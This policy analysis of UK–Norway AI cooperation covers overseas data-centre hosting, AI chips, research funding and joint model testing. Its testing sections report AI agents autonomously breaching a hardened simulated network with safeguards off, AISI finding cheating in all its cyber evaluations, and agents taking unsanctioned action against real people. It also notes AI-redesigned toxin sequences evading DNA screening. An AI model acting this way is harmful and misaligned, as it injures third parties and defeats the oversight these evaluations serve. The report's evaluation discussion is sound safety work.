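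Large amounts of data also take time to move. A petabyte, which is a million gigabytes, takes more than nine days to send over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits a second. Sending a big dataset once and doing all the work on it in Norway is therefore better than sending it back and forth.

| Work | Effect of 20 ms or more | If the link fails for a day | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model or running a scientific simulation | Negligible | Researchers wait for results | Good |
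| Sorting a large archive overnight | Negligible | The job finishes late | Good |
| Backup copies of records | Slight | The copies go out of date | Good, if encrypted |
| An AI assistant for civil servants | Hard to notice | Staff lose it unless a second copy runs at home | Fair |
| Live patient records | Annoying when there are many look-ups | Clinics work from paper | Poor |
| Emergency dispatch | Usually tolerable | People could die | Unsuitable |

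For most of this work, the risk of losing the link is a bigger problem than the delay. The jobs best suited to running abroad are large, can wait, and use data of low sensitivity, as much of the work on a national research computer does.

### The decisions a public body would face

A public body would first have to sort its work by how much harm a leak and a stoppage would each do. The two often differ, as with weather forecasting, where leaked data hurts nobody but an interrupted service can endanger ships. Classified and military computing would need separate security arrangements and would mostly stay in the home country.

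Ownership at Narvik is complicated. Nscale probably owns the chips, but a separate company, Nordscale, will run the site. Nscale owns 51% of Nordscale, and Nordkraft, a local power company, owns the other 49%. Aker led Nscale's $2 billion funding round in March, but Nscale alone will manage the project after absorbing the two companies' joint venture, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026). The parent company is English and plans to list its shares in New York, where Nvidia will be the only holder of a special class of non-voting shares (Rijo, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, 2026). If the operator failed, a public body that owned its machines could move them elsewhere, though moving thousands of chips would take months and they would need another grid connection. A body that rented would also have to find new machines.

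Several countries' laws could apply to the data. Norwegian courts and police have authority over a building in Norway, and British courts have authority over a British operator. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, wherever the data is. That plainly covers Microsoft, and it may well cover Nscale too, since Nscale is building a campus in West Virginia. So even if a British ministry hired a British company to host its data in Norway, American authorities might still be able to obtain the data with a warrant. Encryption helps if the ministry keeps the keys, but chips normally have to decrypt data to work on it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the operator while they work, but the operator can still switch them off.

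Personal data can already move fairly freely in both directions. Norway applies the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and British law accepts every country in the European Economic Area (EEA) as a safe destination. For transfers from Norway to the UK, the European Commission has decided that British law protects personal data adequately, and it renewed that decision in December 2025 for six years. A public body would still need a contract that limits what the host may do with the data, and for health records it would have to assess the risks first.

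The Commission's decision matters even for British data on British citizens. The GDPR applies to a company in Norway that processes British records, and sending the results back to London counts as an export from the EEA. If the EU's Court of Justice struck the decision down, as it has twice done with arrangements for the United States, the British body would need extra contract terms to bring its own data back to the UK. Lawyers should draft those terms in advance.

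Hosting abroad also depends on undersea cables. Nordic and Baltic Ministers for Digitalisation (2024) warned that sabotage or accidents could damage communication cables, and asked for spare routes and solid repair capabilities. The EU has since agreed to fund equipment that Finland, Sweden and Estonia can mount on a vessel when commercial repair ships are not available, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU funds cable preparedness in the Baltic Sea* (2026). This equipment will not help with a break in the North Sea. A British body would need at least two routes that come ashore in different places, and would have to test whether its service still works on the slower one.

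A data centre in Norway could lose power for political as well as technical reasons. Hydropower depends on rain and snow, and Norwegian authorities can ration electricity in a severe shortage. A foreign government's research computer would be politically easy to switch off. Because a contract can provide for compensation but not guarantee electricity, any service that has to keep running needs a second site, preferably in the country that depends on it.

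### Does an ally's data centre make a state more independent?

Six days before signing the Oslo statement, Micaelsen was in Copenhagen, where the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty. According to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026), the ministers said the region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure, and pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables. *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026) describes the joint statement as a commitment to reduce that dependence. Sovereignty will also be among Norway's priorities when it chairs the ministers' cooperation in 2027.

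Buyers are starting to act on the same worry. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that governments and regulated industries in Europe now consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts. President Trump's return to office and restrictions on access to some technologies have made them more nervous about relying on American companies. This account comes from industry executives, some of whom presumably sell European cloud services.

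The case for using an ally's data centre is that few countries can supply everything themselves, so the realistic alternative to a handful of American companies is a wider choice of suppliers in friendly countries. The Norwegian government argued similarly in March, when it said it wanted to work with trusted allies such as Canada to have robust options in AI. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, from November 2025, is also compatible with this approach. Its signatories want Europeans to be able to act in the digital world "without undue reliance on external actors", and reliance on a close ally with a good contract need not be undue. A second site abroad can also make a state safer, because an attack or blackout at home would not destroy both copies of its records.

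However, hosting abroad would still make each country dependent on the other. Britain would rely on Norwegian grid policy and on cables it cannot fully guard, while Norway would be sending public data outside the EEA if it used British sites. Existing dependence on American companies would also remain. Narvik uses Nvidia chips, and Nscale has said that Nvidia does not have to give it priority when supplies are short, according to Dina. A British ministry that used Narvik through Microsoft would still rely on an American supplier, and its computing would also be in a foreign country.

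The argument for allied hosting therefore holds only when the public body can leave its host. A Norwegian host gives it one more option if it can restart the work elsewhere within days because it holds the encryption keys, keeps a current copy at home and uses software that runs on other companies' machines. Otherwise, it has only replaced its dependence on one host with dependence on another. A network of sites in several countries would spread the risk further. The Baltic Review's *Nordic-Baltic AI Gigafactory consortium links Finland, Sweden and the Baltics* (2026) describes one such plan, led by Nokia and Telia, with sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. The plan is still only a proposal, and none of its sites is in Norway or Britain.

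### What would show delivery

Under the test set out earlier, only spending or changed practice counts for compute. The clearest evidence would be a signed contract in which a named public body agrees to run a specific kind of work at a specific site in the other country. A tender, a line in either government's budget, or a Norwegian decision to reserve grid capacity for public computing would be a good early sign. If a service hosted this way matters to the public, officials should also disconnect the foreign site for a day and publish what happened.

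More chips for Microsoft at Narvik would not count, because Nscale agreed to supply them seven months before the ministers met. Trials of new British or Norwegian chips would count only if a public body then moved real work onto them.

The three Narvik buildings and the Norwegian data centre policy are due in 2027, so a British government computer is unlikely to be running in Norway before 2028. A small trial could start much sooner because it wouldn't need a new building or a new law. British researchers could rent a few hundred chips in an existing Norwegian data centre for work that uses no personal data.

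## Trying out new hardware and linking research

Narayan and Micaelsen's item on data centre hosting also covers the demonstration, deployment and commercial adoption of semiconductors and "novel AI hardware" from either country, so the chips in such a trial would not have to come from Nvidia. The phrase usually refers to chips that depart from the GPU, many of them designed for inference, which means running a trained model. For example, Lumai, a company from Oxford, makes processors that calculate with light instead of electrons. The makers of such chips promise more speed or lower electricity use, and buyers need a way to check those claims.

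### Why a new chip needs a first customer

A chip that works perfectly in the laboratory can still be useless in a data centre. Its designers test a handful of chips on calculations they choose, whereas a data centre needs thousands of chips to share a job, pass data to each other, stay cool and run software often written with Nvidia's products in mind. Faults that are rare in a single chip also become common at that scale. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 10,000 will have about 27 failures a day.

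No sensible buyer would order thousands of chips without evidence from a working site, but a chip company cannot produce that evidence until somebody installs its chips. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, concludes that many British companies would struggle to get past the prototype stage without credible early customers, and that the state should be one. It divides the route to market into four steps.

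| Step | What the company has to show | British public support |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | The design works | Grants and help with prototypes, from a £120m innovation budget |
| Demonstrate | A complete system runs real AI models | The Scaling Inference Lab, a test facility with £50m from the research agency ARIA and at least £20m more from the innovation budget |
| Deploy | Researchers can rely on it every day | £400m for specialised chips in a new £750m public supercomputer |
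| Scale | The company can fill large orders at a profit | Up to £150m for a private venture fund, investment from the £500m Sovereign AI Fund, and export finance |

The first large purchase came on 6 December, less than four weeks after the Oslo signing. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million in total. The contracts are an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready for the open market. Ministers had planned to award the contracts in the summer.

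The customer probably matters more to these companies than the money. Fractile alone announced £165 million from private investors in May, more than all three contracts combined. But investors could not give it a place in the AI Research Resource, whose users will find faults that the company's own engineers would miss.

A separate British scheme pays AI companies to develop solutions to problems that the government sets. Sovereign AI, the government programme behind it, initially put the budget at up to £100 million. The figure was £180 million by the time Doubleword and Arondite won the first two contracts at the start of December, according to Wraight (2026) in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*. The companies keep their intellectual property.

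### What Norway could add to the hardware work

Norway will not host the new British supercomputer. In July the outgoing Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked British research organisations whether they could house it. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) rules out sites abroad "at this stage" because the government wants its spending on power, land and skills to leave lasting assets in the UK. The machine should start work in early 2028 with up to 10 MW and grow to 20–30 MW by the 2029/30 financial year. DSIT also reserved £350 million for established hardware and the data centre, so researchers should still have a usable machine if the new chips perform poorly.

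A trial in Norway would therefore need its own chips and its own budget. The best argument for one is that a Norwegian university with no stake in Fractile or OLIX would be a more convincing reference customer than the British government. The government's Sovereign AI Fund has invested in both companies, and Narayan has said that he wants to build British "tech champions", so other buyers may give its order less weight.

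Norway is also an interesting place to test a chip whose main attraction is efficiency. Electricity is cheaper there than in Britain, so the savings do less to justify paying extra for such a chip. But grid connections are scarce, and a system that did the same work with half the power would let an operator do about twice as much computing on an existing connection.

In a small trial, the University of Oslo could install one rack of Fractile or Lumai servers beside ordinary GPUs, run the new Norwegian language model on both for six months, and publish the speed, electricity use per answer and number of breakdowns. Even a bad result would be useful to the next buyer. UK Export Finance, the British export credit agency, is exploring ways to finance British hardware in data centres, including for overseas contracts. Some chips might need an export licence, but that should be manageable between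 NATO allies that also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. The group had 14 members when Norway joined in May, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Timing is the harder problem because the three companies will probably be busy with the British order until 2028.

The two countries are not evenly matched in data centre chips, although the ministers' phrase "from either country" suggests they are. Norway's best-known chip company, Nordic Semiconductor in Trondheim, specialises in low-power wireless chips for small devices. A British hospital or port could try these chips without a data centre.

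Norwegian public funding for chips is also much smaller. Through *Chips EU-calls within semiconductor technologies in 2026*, the Research Council of Norway offers NOK 48 million, roughly £4 million, to Norwegian participants in the Chips Joint Undertaking, an EU research programme. It may increase this by up to 25% if enough good projects apply. The maximum for one project is between NOK 4 million and NOK 15 million, depending on the call and on Norway's role. In most of the calls, the council covers at most 25% of costs for large companies, 35% for small and medium-sized ones and 65% for research organisations, and it requires at least one Norwegian company in the project.

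The British contracts are worth nearly 40 times as much as the Norwegian funding, but the comparison is unfair because the contracts buy chips and the funding pays for research. Norway's closest equivalent to first-customer support is probably the grants that Innovation Norway, the state's business development agency, has long given to small companies that develop a product with a pilot customer.

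Britain joined the same EU chip programme in 2024, when the UK government committed £35 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Horizon Europe Chips Joint Undertaking 2026* advertises awards of up to €70 million for the largest projects, with closing dates in March 2027. A British chip designer and a Norwegian laboratory can therefore already apply together for more money than the two governments are likely to offer themselves.

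### Research routes that are already open

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a family of research councils and other bodies, already has an arrangement called Money Follows Cooperation with its Norwegian counterpart, the Research Council of Norway. A computer scientist in Edinburgh can name a colleague in Trondheim as co-lead on an application to a British council, and if it succeeds, the council pays for both under its own rules. The Research Council of Norway's *How does the 'Money Follows Cooperation' model work?* explains that the same applies in reverse and that there are normally no special bilateral calls. Researchers instead compete in ordinary national calls that the councils have opened to the other country.

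UKRI's *International agreements* lists five British councils as taking part, including the one for engineering and physical sciences, which funds much of Britain's AI research. The biology council and Innovate UK, which funds companies, do not take part. Their absence is awkward because, in the statement, ministers want to connect businesses and talk about biotechnology.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is the larger route. Both countries are associated members, so their researchers can apply on much the same terms as those in the EU. Norway has taken part since the programme began in 2021 and Britain since January 2024. Evroux (2026), in *Research and innovation*, counted 5,970 British participations by 9 January 2026, with €1.32 billion in net EU funding. Among associated countries, only Norway had received more money. British companies, including chip start-ups, cannot use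 the programme's "accelerator", which supports young technology firms.

The current programme ends in 2027, and both countries will have to settle their places in its successor, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The European Commission has proposed moving much of the industrial research, including digital technology, to a new competitiveness fund. Evroux notes that Britain might have to join that fund as well to stay eligible. If it stayed out, British and Norwegian companies would lose their best shared source of research money just as the AI cooperation was getting started.

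The natural partners on the Norwegian side are the six national AI research centres. They share NOK 1.3 billion over five years, according to NTNU's *AI for Ocean and Health*, which averages about NOK 43 million per centre per year. Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo, hosts SURE-AI, which works on sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI. Simula also takes part in two other centres, MishMash and AID. AID studies AI for decisions and works with the energy company Equinor. The Norwegian government's speech at its opening, *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*, also mentions research partners abroad.

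Universities can also use the North Sea University Partnership (NSUP), which offers seed funding for joint projects. The two governments strengthened it in a December 2025 addendum to their Strategic Partnership declaration, according to NSUP (2026). NSUP's priorities are energy, maritime matters and security, so an AI project would have to fit one of those. The countries' education ministers have also signed a memorandum on research, innovation and skills, as NSUP's *Agreement Signed to Increase Knowledge Cooperation with the United Kingdom* reports. NHO, the Norwegian employers' confederation, is a likely contact for businesses. In NHO's *Intensjonserklæring*, leading Norwegian companies agreed to work together on industrial AI and quantum research, partly because they see relying on a few very large foreign firms as a strategic risk.

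### What a bilateral scheme could add

With so many funding routes already open, a new one needs a justification. One reason is the number of partners required. A standard Horizon project needs partners in at least three countries, including an EU member, so a British laboratory and a Norwegian one cannot apply by themselves. Money Follows Cooperation allows a project with two partners, but they must compete against every other proposal in a national call. A joint call could reserve money for a subject both governments care about, such as AI for offshore energy, and accept the companies that the present agreement excludes. It could also give the winners time on both countries' public supercomputers, which a research grant does not guarantee.

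Joint projects need not cost much. If the UK and Norway each put in £3 million, they could fund six projects of £1 million each. Norway's £3 million would be about what one of its AI centres receives in a year.

Small bilateral schemes take a lot of administration for a few grants, which is a good reason to prefer Money Follows Cooperation to a joint call. UKRI and the Research Council could open their existing AI calls to each other and add Innovate UK and the biology council to the agreement. That would probably do more good for less money, but ministers may prefer a joint call because it would make a better announcement.

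### AI combined with other technologies

In the text that the UK government published, the ministers promised only conversation about AI combined with quantum technologies, biotechnology and robotics.

Biological design shows why the subject deserves more than a seminar. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with known sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins. This works well against somebody who copies a known toxin, but AI protein-design tools can propose a version with a very different sequence that might do the same harm, and software that looks for close matches can miss it. Microsoft researchers and several partners tested this on computers and reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening tools had missed many of the redesigned sequences. Updated tools caught most of them, but not all. The team did not make the toxins, so nobody knows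 how many would have worked, and an attacker would still need considerable laboratory skill.

A regulator who looked only at AI models, or only at DNA suppliers, could easily miss this problem. A single country cannot solve it either, because a customer whom a British supplier turns away can try a supplier abroad. If British and Norwegian officials compared their screening rules and found a gap, the conversation would have been worth having. (Testing whether a model helps with such work is a job for AISI.)

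Both countries have funding available for quantum technologies. Britain announced £140 million for eleven quantum computing companies in early December, and DSIT left room for a quantum module in the new supercomputer. Norway's chip research budget covers two EU calls on quantum chips, worth €50 million in total, although large Norwegian companies get no national funding for them. Researchers from both countries could join the same project. Robotics has the least backing in the statement, but it raises a separate safety question because a robot may act on a wrong answer before anyone has time to object, whereas a person who sees one on a screen can ignore it.

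### Evidence of delivery

A joint research call with a budget and a closing date would be evidence that the Oslo statement had an effect, and the evidence would be stronger once the funders had named the winners. For hardware, the evidence would be a trial at a named site with published results, followed by a public purchase. The British contracts of 6 December are not evidence, because ministers planned them in June and the chips are for a British machine. A British–Norwegian project under the current EU chip calls would not be evidence either, because those calls would have opened without the statement.

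The memorandum would be the obvious place to name a funding call or a hardware trial. Funders usually need several months to agree on rules and several more to judge applications, so if the memorandum appeared in spring 2027, the first grants would probably follow in 2028. A trial with one rack of servers could be quicker if a company had chips to spare. A joint paper from the exchange of views would exceed what the ministers promised, and a change to either country's DNA screening rules would be a much better result.

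## Testing advanced AI models together

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and AI Norway, which the ministers want to work together on testing, do very different jobs. The British government founded AISI in 2023 as a research organisation. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Norway launched AI Norway in June 2026 to advise organisations that want to use AI. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, the then minister, Karianne Tung, said it was for those who do not know whether they are allowed to use AI, do not know where to begin, or cannot afford consultants. AI Norway also helps to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision before selling them, according to an annex to a committee report from Stortinget.

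| | AISI | AI Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Research on the risks of frontier AI | Advice on responsible use, with model evaluation to be added |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | "Small", according to its director |
| Money | £100 million in start-up funding for its forerunner in 2023 | NOK 45.1 million (about £3.4 million) proposed for 2027 |
| Unreleased models | Access through voluntary agreements with companies | No known access |

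The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. The two sums in the table cover different periods, but other figures show a similar gap. By February 2026, AISI and its partners had raised £27 million, about eight times AI Norway's proposed budget, for a single grant programme on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

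AISI also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which is useful mainly for testing open-weight models. Anybody can download these models, but an institute needs its own chips to run them. Closed models run on their developers' machines, so the tester only needs an account.

Access to unreleased models is harder to match. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and it has added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. No law requires these companies to give AISI access, so it depends on their trust.

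Model evaluation is a new task for AI Norway. The Norwegian government has set aside NOK 30 million of the NOK 45.1 million for safety and model evaluation. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Ruud (2026), who runs a Norwegian AI company, calls the task a fairly big order for an organisation of AI Norway's size. Ruud reads the budget proposal to mean that AI Norway will test some models itself and take methods, tools and assessments from expert groups abroad. If so, the Norwegian plan already depended on help from a body like AISI before the ministers met in Oslo.

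### Why cyber questions go through NCSC and NSM

Under the text published by the UK government, AISI and AI Norway will share good practice on testing, "including as they relate to cybersecurity, via NCSC and NSM". The most likely reason for involving NCSC and NSM is secrecy, since the two institutes need a safe way to share details of how a model broke into a network. NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and both it and NSM have vetted staff and systems for classified material. AI Norway is part of a civilian agency and mostly publishes advice.

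The two security authorities can also act on what they learn. NSM helps prevent, detect and handle digital attacks, and the Norwegian government has proposed giving it another NOK 190 million in 2027 (Røise, 2026, *NSM rustes opp med 190 millioner*). That increase is more than six times what AI Norway would get for safety and evaluation. In Britain, NCSC helps run a centre that is exploring how to use frontier AI to defend government systems, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

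The drawback is that an engineer at AI Norway with a question about a cyber test may have to wait for two more agencies. The ministers also named no such channel for models that act against their operators' wishes, or for biological risks, where findings can be just as dangerous to publish as those from cyber tests.

### How testers run an evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when Narayan and Micaelsen signed the statement. The test ran from 10 to 13 November, and AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

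Testers first choose a risk and turn it into a question that an experiment can answer. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. AISI asked, roughly, whether a model could break into a well-protected company network without human help. AISI already had an easier test, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Testers can no longer use a test to compare the best models once all of them pass it.

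The next step is to build the task, which for cyber risks is often a simulated network called a range. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its new range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had included a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the practices security experts recommend. This makes the test more realistic but a failure harder to interpret, since a model could fail because it lacks the ability or because there is no way in.

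Testers then need a version of the model that suits what they are measuring. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI let AISI use its models with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI wanted to know the most the models could do, because an attacker might get round the safeguards. The results therefore don't measure how well the safeguards work.

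A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. This does not prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. The older model's failures suggest that the network was not trivially easy.

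Comparing the model with people shows how much skill a task demands. The AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for its easier network. Timing real experts would give stronger evidence, but they are expensive and few can spare several days.

Finally, the testers report their results, usually in more than one version, because the developer and the security authorities need details that the public should not have. AISI said publicly that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

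### What the result leaves open

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The error is easy to fix, and a second institute could repeat the test without it.

The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. A typical run lasted more than 15 hours, a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed by a competent security team. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. AISI's result is strong evidence that the models can find and follow a route into a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they could do so while somebody tried to stop them.

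Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, which AI Norway could easily afford, but it would struggle to provide the five months of specialist work needed to build the network. So the most valuable thing AISI could share is probably the finished test environment, along with somebody who knows how to run it.

Such a test is also hard to run safely. This year the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security but says some of that work is unfinished. If this can happen to the most experienced government testers, AI Norway should not begin with dangerous cyber tests on its own computers.

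### Five ways to work together

| Form of cooperation | What Norway gains | What Britain gains | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Years of experience at little cost | Comments from new users | The most useful details may be secret |
| Seconding staff | An engineer who has run real tests | An extra pair of hands | Security vetting, and few people to spare |
| Dividing risks | A manageable task of its own | Results that it lacks the staff or language to produce | Each side must trust the other's work |
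| Repeating each other's tests | Practice, with a known result to check against | An independent check | Access to the same version of the model |
| Testing jointly | A say in the design | Findings backed by two governments | The developer's consent |

AISI published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and has since added tools for reading through what a model did during a test. AI Norway can use all of this without an agreement, so the cooperation will add something only if Norwegian staff get help or material that AISI does not publish.

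A secondment is probably the best early step. A Norwegian engineer who spent a year at AISI would learn the many small decisions that written methods leave out, and would know whom to call afterwards. But AI Norway is so small that it would miss even one good engineer, and a private company might hire that engineer at the end of the year.

Dividing the risks would make sense where Norway has an advantage. For example, AI Norway could test whether models refuse dangerous requests as reliably in Norwegian as in English. This needs fluent speakers more than a large budget. AISI already tests in several languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. Norway could also build tests around offshore energy or shipping, with engineers who know those systems.

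Company confidentiality limits the more ambitious options. A developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to Norway. If AISI passed on details without permission, the company could stop cooperating, and Britain would lose much more than Norway had gained. AISI would need to ask for consent when it arranges access, and some companies may refuse to deal with another government weeks before a launch.

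Open-weight models avoid most of this problem. The AI Security Institute found this summer that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and AI Norway could test such a model together without asking its developer. They would be studying last spring's capabilities, which is a disadvantage when models improve this fast. But public bodies still need to know what these models can do, because anyone can download them and they can't be recalled.

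### When two institutes get different results

Evaluators who test the same model often report very different figures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives the model a success rate of 63% on its easy challenges, 39% on its hard ones and zero on its hardest. The same model succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. Both results can be right, since the tasks were different. Scores are not necessarily comparable even when evaluators have worked together. Irregular had helped AISI build some of its earlier tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

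Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different results by chance. In a hypothetical example, AISI and AI Norway each give a model the same task ten times, and it succeeds six times at AISI and nine times at AI Norway. A minister who saw 60% in one report and 90% in the other would probably conclude that one institute had made a mistake.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily chance could produce this gap. If the 15 successes were spread at random across two sets of ten runs, the split would be at least as uneven as six and nine about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.30). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they treat a difference as real, so these results do not establish one. Ten runs each are also too few to establish that the institutes agree.

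With 30 runs each and the same success rates, the institutes would see 18 and 27 successes, and p would fall to about 0.015, which would be good evidence of a real difference. Thirty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $5,000, so cost doesn't justify a small sample in this case.

More runs help only if the institutes test under the same conditions. The median run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. A tester who stopped every run after 12 hours would have recorded at most six successes instead of twelve, with the same model and network. More generally, AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing power. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so two institutes could disagree about whether the same run succeeded.

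AISI and AI Norway should therefore write a shared protocol before the first run. It should specify the model version, the permitted tools, the time and spending limits, the number of runs, the definition of success, and how to count runs that crash. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score covers only the runs that finished, and an institute that counted unfinished runs as failures might have reported a lower score. Testers who set these rules afterwards can be tempted to choose whichever ones give the result they expected.

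### What earlier joint tests achieved

Britain has done most of its joint testing with the United States. Under an agreement signed in April 2024, the two countries' institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They published both reports in late 2024, after the models were released. The tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model, something that had not been done before. There is little public evidence that the tests changed either release.

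The partnership survived a change of government in both countries and a change of name at both institutes. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. A clear joint finding by two governments about a foreign model is a useful precedent for Norway, but both institutes had years of practice and their own technical teams.

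A wider network of institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 its members reported on a joint exercise testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice, and AISI's account of the meeting still refers to "open questions in AI measurement". The network has mainly produced shared methods, and its members have not merged their testing.

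Norway was not a founding member and seems not to have joined since. The EU's membership does not cover Norway, which is outside the EU. AISI could invite Norwegian staff to observe a joint exercise, or Britain could support a Norwegian application to join. Either step would put AI Norway in contact with many more colleagues than one bilateral agreement can.

Norway will also have to compete with Australia, Canada and Germany for time from some of the same AISI experts. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

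### Norway's own preparations

On 13 November, the day after the signing, Norway announced an eight-member expert group on AI and national security. Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet university, leads the group, and its recommendations are due by 1 March 2027 (Teige, 2026, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*). The group first met on the day it was announced, and its subjects range from biological weapons to AI that escapes human control (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*). Lysne has previously led state inquiries into digital vulnerability and national control of infrastructure, so he has experience turning technical findings into advice for ministers.

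Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler* that the government will use that advice in a new national AI strategy and a revised national security strategy, both due in the first half of 2027. Norway's current AI strategy dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. If the memorandum with Britain took as long as the green industry one, it would come about a month after Lysne's report. Officials could then use the report to decide which risks Norway should test for itself and which to leave to AISI. If they sign before they have the report, they may promise work that the new strategy does not support.

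Another reason for Norway to hurry is that it will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector. AI Norway could share what it learns from AISI with Norway's neighbours, several of which are also too small to build large testing teams.

Jørgenrud (2026), in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*, reports that Tek Norge, a technology industry group, considers the government's NOK 120 million for AI too small, though an industry group can be expected to ask for more. Sværen (2026), in *KI-Norge trenger mer enn gode ambisjoner*, argues more broadly that a country has little freedom to act if it lacks the skills to understand and evaluate the technology it depends on. This is also a reason not to leave everything to AISI, because Norway needs enough experts of its own to notice when a British result does not apply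 to a Norwegian hospital.

### Can testing models make a society safe?

Stefano Nichele, a professor at Østfold University College, welcomes the new money for AI Norway but thinks testing models is not enough. *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn* (Nichele, 2026) distinguishes between a model, an agent and a society of agents. An agent combines a model with instructions, memory, tools and permission to act. Its memory can change its later behaviour without any new training, so a model that behaved well in a test may behave badly after months of use. Agents that each behave acceptably can also reinforce one another's mistakes or shut people out when they work together. Nichele wants AI Norway's mandate to cover all three.

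The objection is correct but limited, and a certificate declaring a model "safe" would be misleading. But finding danger in a model is useful, even though finding none would prove little. After Zero Energy, NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, which they could start doing without a theory of agent societies. The distinction between models and agents is also less clear in practice, because AISI's cyber tests already give a model tools and let it act for many hours. Nichele himself agrees that safer models are necessary.

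His argument does suggest a sensible division of work. AISI is better placed to test new models, while AI Norway is closer to the public bodies that will use agents. Ruud gives the example of a council choosing a system to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes misses an exception in the council's own rules, and another passes more questions to staff. The better choice depends on whether the council cares more about its phone queue or about wrong answers, which a laboratory in London cannot decide. If 20 councils were considering similar systems, one thorough investigation by AI Norway could save them from repeating the work or buying the wrong product.

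AI Norway would have a conflict in that role, since it is supposed to both encourage the use of AI and warn about its risks. It could reduce the conflict by publishing its tests, so that a council could see how it reached its advice.

### Signs of real cooperation on testing

On the scale set out earlier, a Norwegian engineer working at AISI would count as exchange of information. A joint report on an open-weight model, with the protocol included and every run counted, would qualify as joint output. A Norwegian repeat of Zero Energy with the setup error fixed would be even better, though the public might see only a summary.

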